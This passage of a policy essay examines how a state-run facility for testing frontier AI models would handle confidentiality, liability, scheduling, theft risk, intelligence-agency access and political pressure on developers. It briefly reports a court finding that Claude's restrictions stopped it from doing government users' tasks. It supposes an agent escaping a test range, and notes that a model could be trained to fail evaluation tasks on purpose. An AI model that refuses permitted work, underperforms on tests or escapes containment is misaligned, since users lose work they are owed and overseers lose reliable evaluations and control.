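The developer should receive the full record of any test it commissions, and the public should at least learn the test's scope and date. How much the government should see is harder to settle. Developers may avoid the tests most likely to embarrass them if officials can read everything, but without any access, officials might not hear about an urgent danger at a facility they pay for.

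A workable rule would list in advance the findings that the operator must report to the government, such as an escape from the range or a serious flaw in widely used software. Other findings would stay with the developer unless it agreed to share them. Hurel and colleagues recommend a similar duty to developers, requiring evaluators to tell them about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours.

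They also recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data after a test. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and somebody then put the full weights on a public file-sharing network. The facility should therefore promptly delete any copy of a developer's weights. It should keep the logs for longer, in a sealed archive.

### Who pays for damage

At the Molecular Foundry, a user's institution has to sign an agreement covering liability and intellectual property before a project can begin. SLAC does not negotiate its agreement's indemnity clause, which settles who covers certain losses, so even a public university that cannot accept the clause will probably have to go elsewhere. Standard terms save months of legal work and treat every user alike.

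An AI facility would have to cover much larger losses. If its negligence let someone steal a frontier model, the developer could lose billions of dollars, which no university or nonprofit operator could pay. Developers would probably keep their weights on their own systems unless the government agreed to cover at least part of that loss. This guarantee should be capped and leave developers with some of the risk, or they would have less reason to check the facility's security.

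If an agent escaped and damaged a stranger's computers, the victim should not have to wait for compensation while the operator and the developer blamed each other. The operator and developer could insure against such damage jointly, pay the victim first and divide the cost afterwards. The operator would normally be responsible for faulty containment, and the developer for hiding what it knew about the model's behaviour. Hurel and colleagues also suggest protecting researchers from legal claims over work done in good faith. That protection should not stop outsiders who are harmed from claiming compensation from the facility.

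A completed test could also affect later lawsuits. Khan notes that lawmakers have to choose whether following safety rules protects a company from liability or only counts as evidence that the company took care. For a voluntary test, evidence of care is the better choice, because the developer selects what to test and might select something easy, and no range covers every way a released model could cause harm.

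### Settling queues before a release

Popular research facilities can have long queues. FRIB, a nuclear physics facility at Michigan State University, can accommodate only about 30% of the beam time researchers request (FRIB 2025). A committee of scientists reviews non-proprietary proposals and recommends which should go ahead. Energy Department facilities invite proposals at regular intervals. That schedule suits an experiment planned a year ahead, but not a model due for release next month.

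An AI facility should rank tests by the harm a model might do, how soon the developer plans to release it, and whether another suitable range is free. It should not sell places in the queue, because the richest developers would buy them. In the example, two ranges have room for 40 campaigns a year and the developers need 30, so the operator could keep ten places for urgent tests and repeats. Developers should pay for places they book but don't use, or they would reserve more time than they need.

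Sometimes two equally urgent models will still arrive in the same week. The operator could then give each a short test for the most serious risks before fully testing either. If neither had priority, a random draw would be fair and quick.

A facility also needs a rule for tests that finish late. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan objects that this check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. A voluntary facility could not delay a release, but it could give the developer its partial results and state publicly that the test was incomplete.

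The booking calendar should be kept confidential, because a developer that saw a rival reserve four weeks of testing in March could guess when the rival's next model would appear. The operator should show each developer only its own bookings and the free dates, and change the pattern of free dates enough that nobody can work out other developers' bookings.

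## What are the dangers of testing many developers' models in a state-run system?

A state-run system would collect several companies' most valuable secrets in a few places. The same state also spies, buys AI for its armed forces and sometimes has disputes with the companies it would serve. Good engineering can make theft less likely but can't stop officials from misusing the secrets they hold.

### One place to steal from

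Suppose six developers each face a 5% chance a year of losing a model's weights to thieves, and a shared test site with the same level of security takes a copy of each model. If break-ins at different places are independent, each model's annual risk of theft rises from 5% to almost 10%, because thieves have two places to try. They could also steal all six models in one break-in at the test site.

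| Where the weights are | Chance that thieves steal at least one model | Chance that they steal all six |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the developers | 26% | Almost zero |
| Also at one shared site | 30% | 5% |
| Also at two sites, with three models at each | 34% | 0.25% |

Splitting the models between two sites cuts the chance that thieves steal all of them from 5% to 0.25%, but it raises the chance that they steal some, because they have a second target. The two sites would also need different software and administrators, because a single flaw that could open both would push the 0.25% back towards 5%.

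Leaving the weights with the developers removes this extra risk and works for most tests of what an agent can do, but not for a classified test on a fully sealed network. Even without the weights, the site would hold other information worth stealing, such as records of the attacks each model can complete, the prompts that defeat its safeguards, and the weak points a red team found in the developer's servers.

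CISA, a US government security agency, has already exposed records like these. In January 2024 an intruder got into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where chemical plants had filed their security plans, assessments of their own weaknesses, and staff details for terrorism checks. The intruder exploited a remote-access device made by Ivanti, days after CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's devices. The law behind the chemical security programme had expired the previous summer, but CISA still had the records.

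CISA told the plants in June that it had encrypted the files and had found no evidence that data was stolen. One case is weak evidence of how often such break-ins happen, and the encryption may have prevented serious harm. Still, the plants waited about five months for a formal notice. A shared AI facility should promise to warn its users within days and should delete data it no longer needs.

Even a programme without a test site collects confidential information. AI laboratories gave confidential customer lists to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Those lists supplied the names of the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models. A spy who obtained the names could pick the partner with the weakest security and try to reach the model through it.

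A fault can also spread through a shared system, as Irregular's open connections did in 2026. Giving each tenant separate machines would not stop a mistake in the common design from affecting all of them.

### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving access for security tests of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model.

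Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered", so a developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous would be showing it to an agency that might want to use it for hacking. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

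The NSA can already buy access to many models. Testing could also give it versions with the safeguards switched off, and knowledge of previously unknown flaws that the models find in ordinary software.

The United States has a procedure for deciding what to do with such flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in 2017:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
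2. The secretariat informs the other agencies. Each has five business days to state whether the flaw matters to its work and whether it agrees with the first agency's recommendation.
3. If they disagree, they try to settle the matter between them. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA, then decides by consensus or by vote. An agency that objects can take the case to the National Security Council.
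4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations.

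Mistakes by a government agency can cause serious harm. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before someone stole the hacking tool built on it. In May 2017 criminals used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and organisations in many other countries.

The process is poorly suited to AI testing. It covers flaws in products, so it does not restrict what an agency does with the model itself. The charter also allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with private partners, and a confidentiality agreement with a developer might qualify. A committee that considers flaws one at a time also could not keep up with a model that finds hundreds. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the process must change because AI will discover so many flaws.

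AI may also change the agencies' incentives. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that faster discovery of flaws could leave government hackers with fewer to use. An agency with fewer flaws might try harder to keep each one secret, but a secret flaw is worth less if a criminal with a similar model can find it a few weeks later.

The best response is to keep the intelligence agencies out of the facility. A civilian agency or an independent nonprofit could run the tests under a contract that requires it to report every new software flaw directly to the software's maker. This should work well for flaws, because the NSA can't keep a flaw secret once the maker has the report.

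Separating the testers from the intelligence agencies would protect the models less reliably if Congress had not assigned the work by law, because a president could then move it to another agency at any time. A White House directive of June 2026 told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had already disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Complete separation would also deprive the testers of some of the NSA's knowledge of how foreign states attack.

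### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A developer may find it hard to refuse a voluntary service from a government that can hurt its business. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest example of how far such pressure can go, though the dispute wasn't about testing.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days from 24 February 2026 to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February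 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite conclusions.

| | Trial court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
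| Whose actions the law concerns | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish a critic | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, it received prompt notice and could respond afterwards |

The Pentagon argued that it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models working as the military needed. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found ample support for this concern. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude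 would perform as intended.

Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for its public views. The Californian court agreed, and found little evidence of any real security risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, one of its senior officials emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

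Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The danger for other developers is that reasons that might justify a formal security label for one company could apply to them too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in Washington. That description fits every frontier model. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

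On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still ongoing in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the Californian ruling prevents the wider ban.

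After the president's order, eight agencies outside the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products. They included the Energy Department, which owns national laboratories; the Treasury, which helps manage Gold Eagle; and Homeland Security, the parent of CISA. Ending use of a company's products is different from refusing to protect it, but a developer in the same position could reasonably doubt that the government would still warn it about foreign spies, or that a government red team would keep its weaknesses confidential.

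### Pressure inside the voluntary scheme

The testing scheme itself provides more direct evidence of pressure. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order ruled out creating a mandatory licence, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. It also reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, saying publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request, and that the administration cleared a broad release in July.

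The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear. However, a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, makes the narrower point in Breaking Defense (2026) that even if a company declines to hand over its model, it can't refuse the label "covered frontier model" or see the classified test behind that label.

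Courts offer some protection. The California court blocked the broad measures against Anthropic within about a month. But in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, so a company may be penalized for months before it learns whether the penalty was lawful.

Congress could also forbid agencies to consider a developer's refusal to test, or its test results, when they buy products or set export controls. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a fixed time limit on each review, after which the developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Developers would also get written reasons and a right of appeal. These rules would make pressure on developers easier to prove and resist, though an official could still hint that cooperation would be wise.

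Commercial testing ranges would also help, because a developer that can book one has less to lose by refusing a public range. But developers have no private alternative for classified warnings or searches of intelligence files, so the services that best justify state involvement also give officials the most leverage.

### The lawsuit over the secret framework

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued four government bodies on 1 September 2026 to obtain the White House's testing framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

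The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite its September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

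Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld all 60 pages. For the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, officials cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the need to keep internal deliberations private. Another 28 records told AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access, and for these the government also cited commercial confidentiality. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

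Some lawmakers have also attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Senator Ted Budd supports the NSA's involvement, but objected to officials reportedly telling CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, points out that the published results had warned researchers and businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

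The case for secrecy is strongest for the content of the tests. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them to avoid the "covered" label, and a foreign government could learn from them which hacking methods worry the NSA. The partner list also deserves some protection, since attackers could use it to choose targets.

The same reasons don't justify hiding the rules. De Mooy notes that American export controls have long published their thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. An AI threshold could also be public. A common measure is the amount of computing used in training, typically 10²⁶ operations. A developer can stay just below the threshold or add abilities cheaply after training, so De Mooy would use it only to decide which models need closer examination. The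 government could also publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

Secrecy also creates problems for allies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access to American models it needs for its own tests.

### Who gets in

According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access to advanced models in August 2026, but the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lose out. The use of customer lists supports this expectation, because lists that include a bank already buying from a leading laboratory may leave out a university group or a small security company.

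The Center for American Progress imagines a worse abuse, in which officials give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if the criteria are secret.

Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the scheme also leaves out open-weight models. Their developers avoid a possible delay but miss an expert test at the only stage when it could prevent a release. Federal agencies also buy from some of the companies they test, so officials may be reluctant to offend a supplier they depend on.

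Besides publishing its criteria and reserving places for small users, the government could give written reasons for each refusal and report each year how many applications it received and accepted from companies of each size. These measures would be better at exposing favouritism than preventing it, because large companies could still afford better applications and more staff in Washington.

### What a pass proves

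De Mooy expects companies to advertise that their models completed the government's review. Customers might then mistake a narrow test of hacking ability for a general approval, although the test would not measure other risks, such as the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

Even within its subject, a good result can mislead. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. In ten attempts it will fail every time with probability

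0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

About a third of such tests would therefore record no successes at all. A criminal who ran the same model 50 times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

More attempts would narrow this gap, but testers have limited resources. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing.

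The obvious remedy is to limit what developers may claim. Besides publishing the scope and date of each test, the facility could use its contract to forbid words such as "approved" or "certified" and to require any announcement to state the version tested and the number of attempts. These rules would help professional buyers, who read such details, more than the general public, who may remember only that the government tested the model. The contract should also end a developer's right to cite the test once it changes the model or its safeguards, because customers may no longer be using the version tested.
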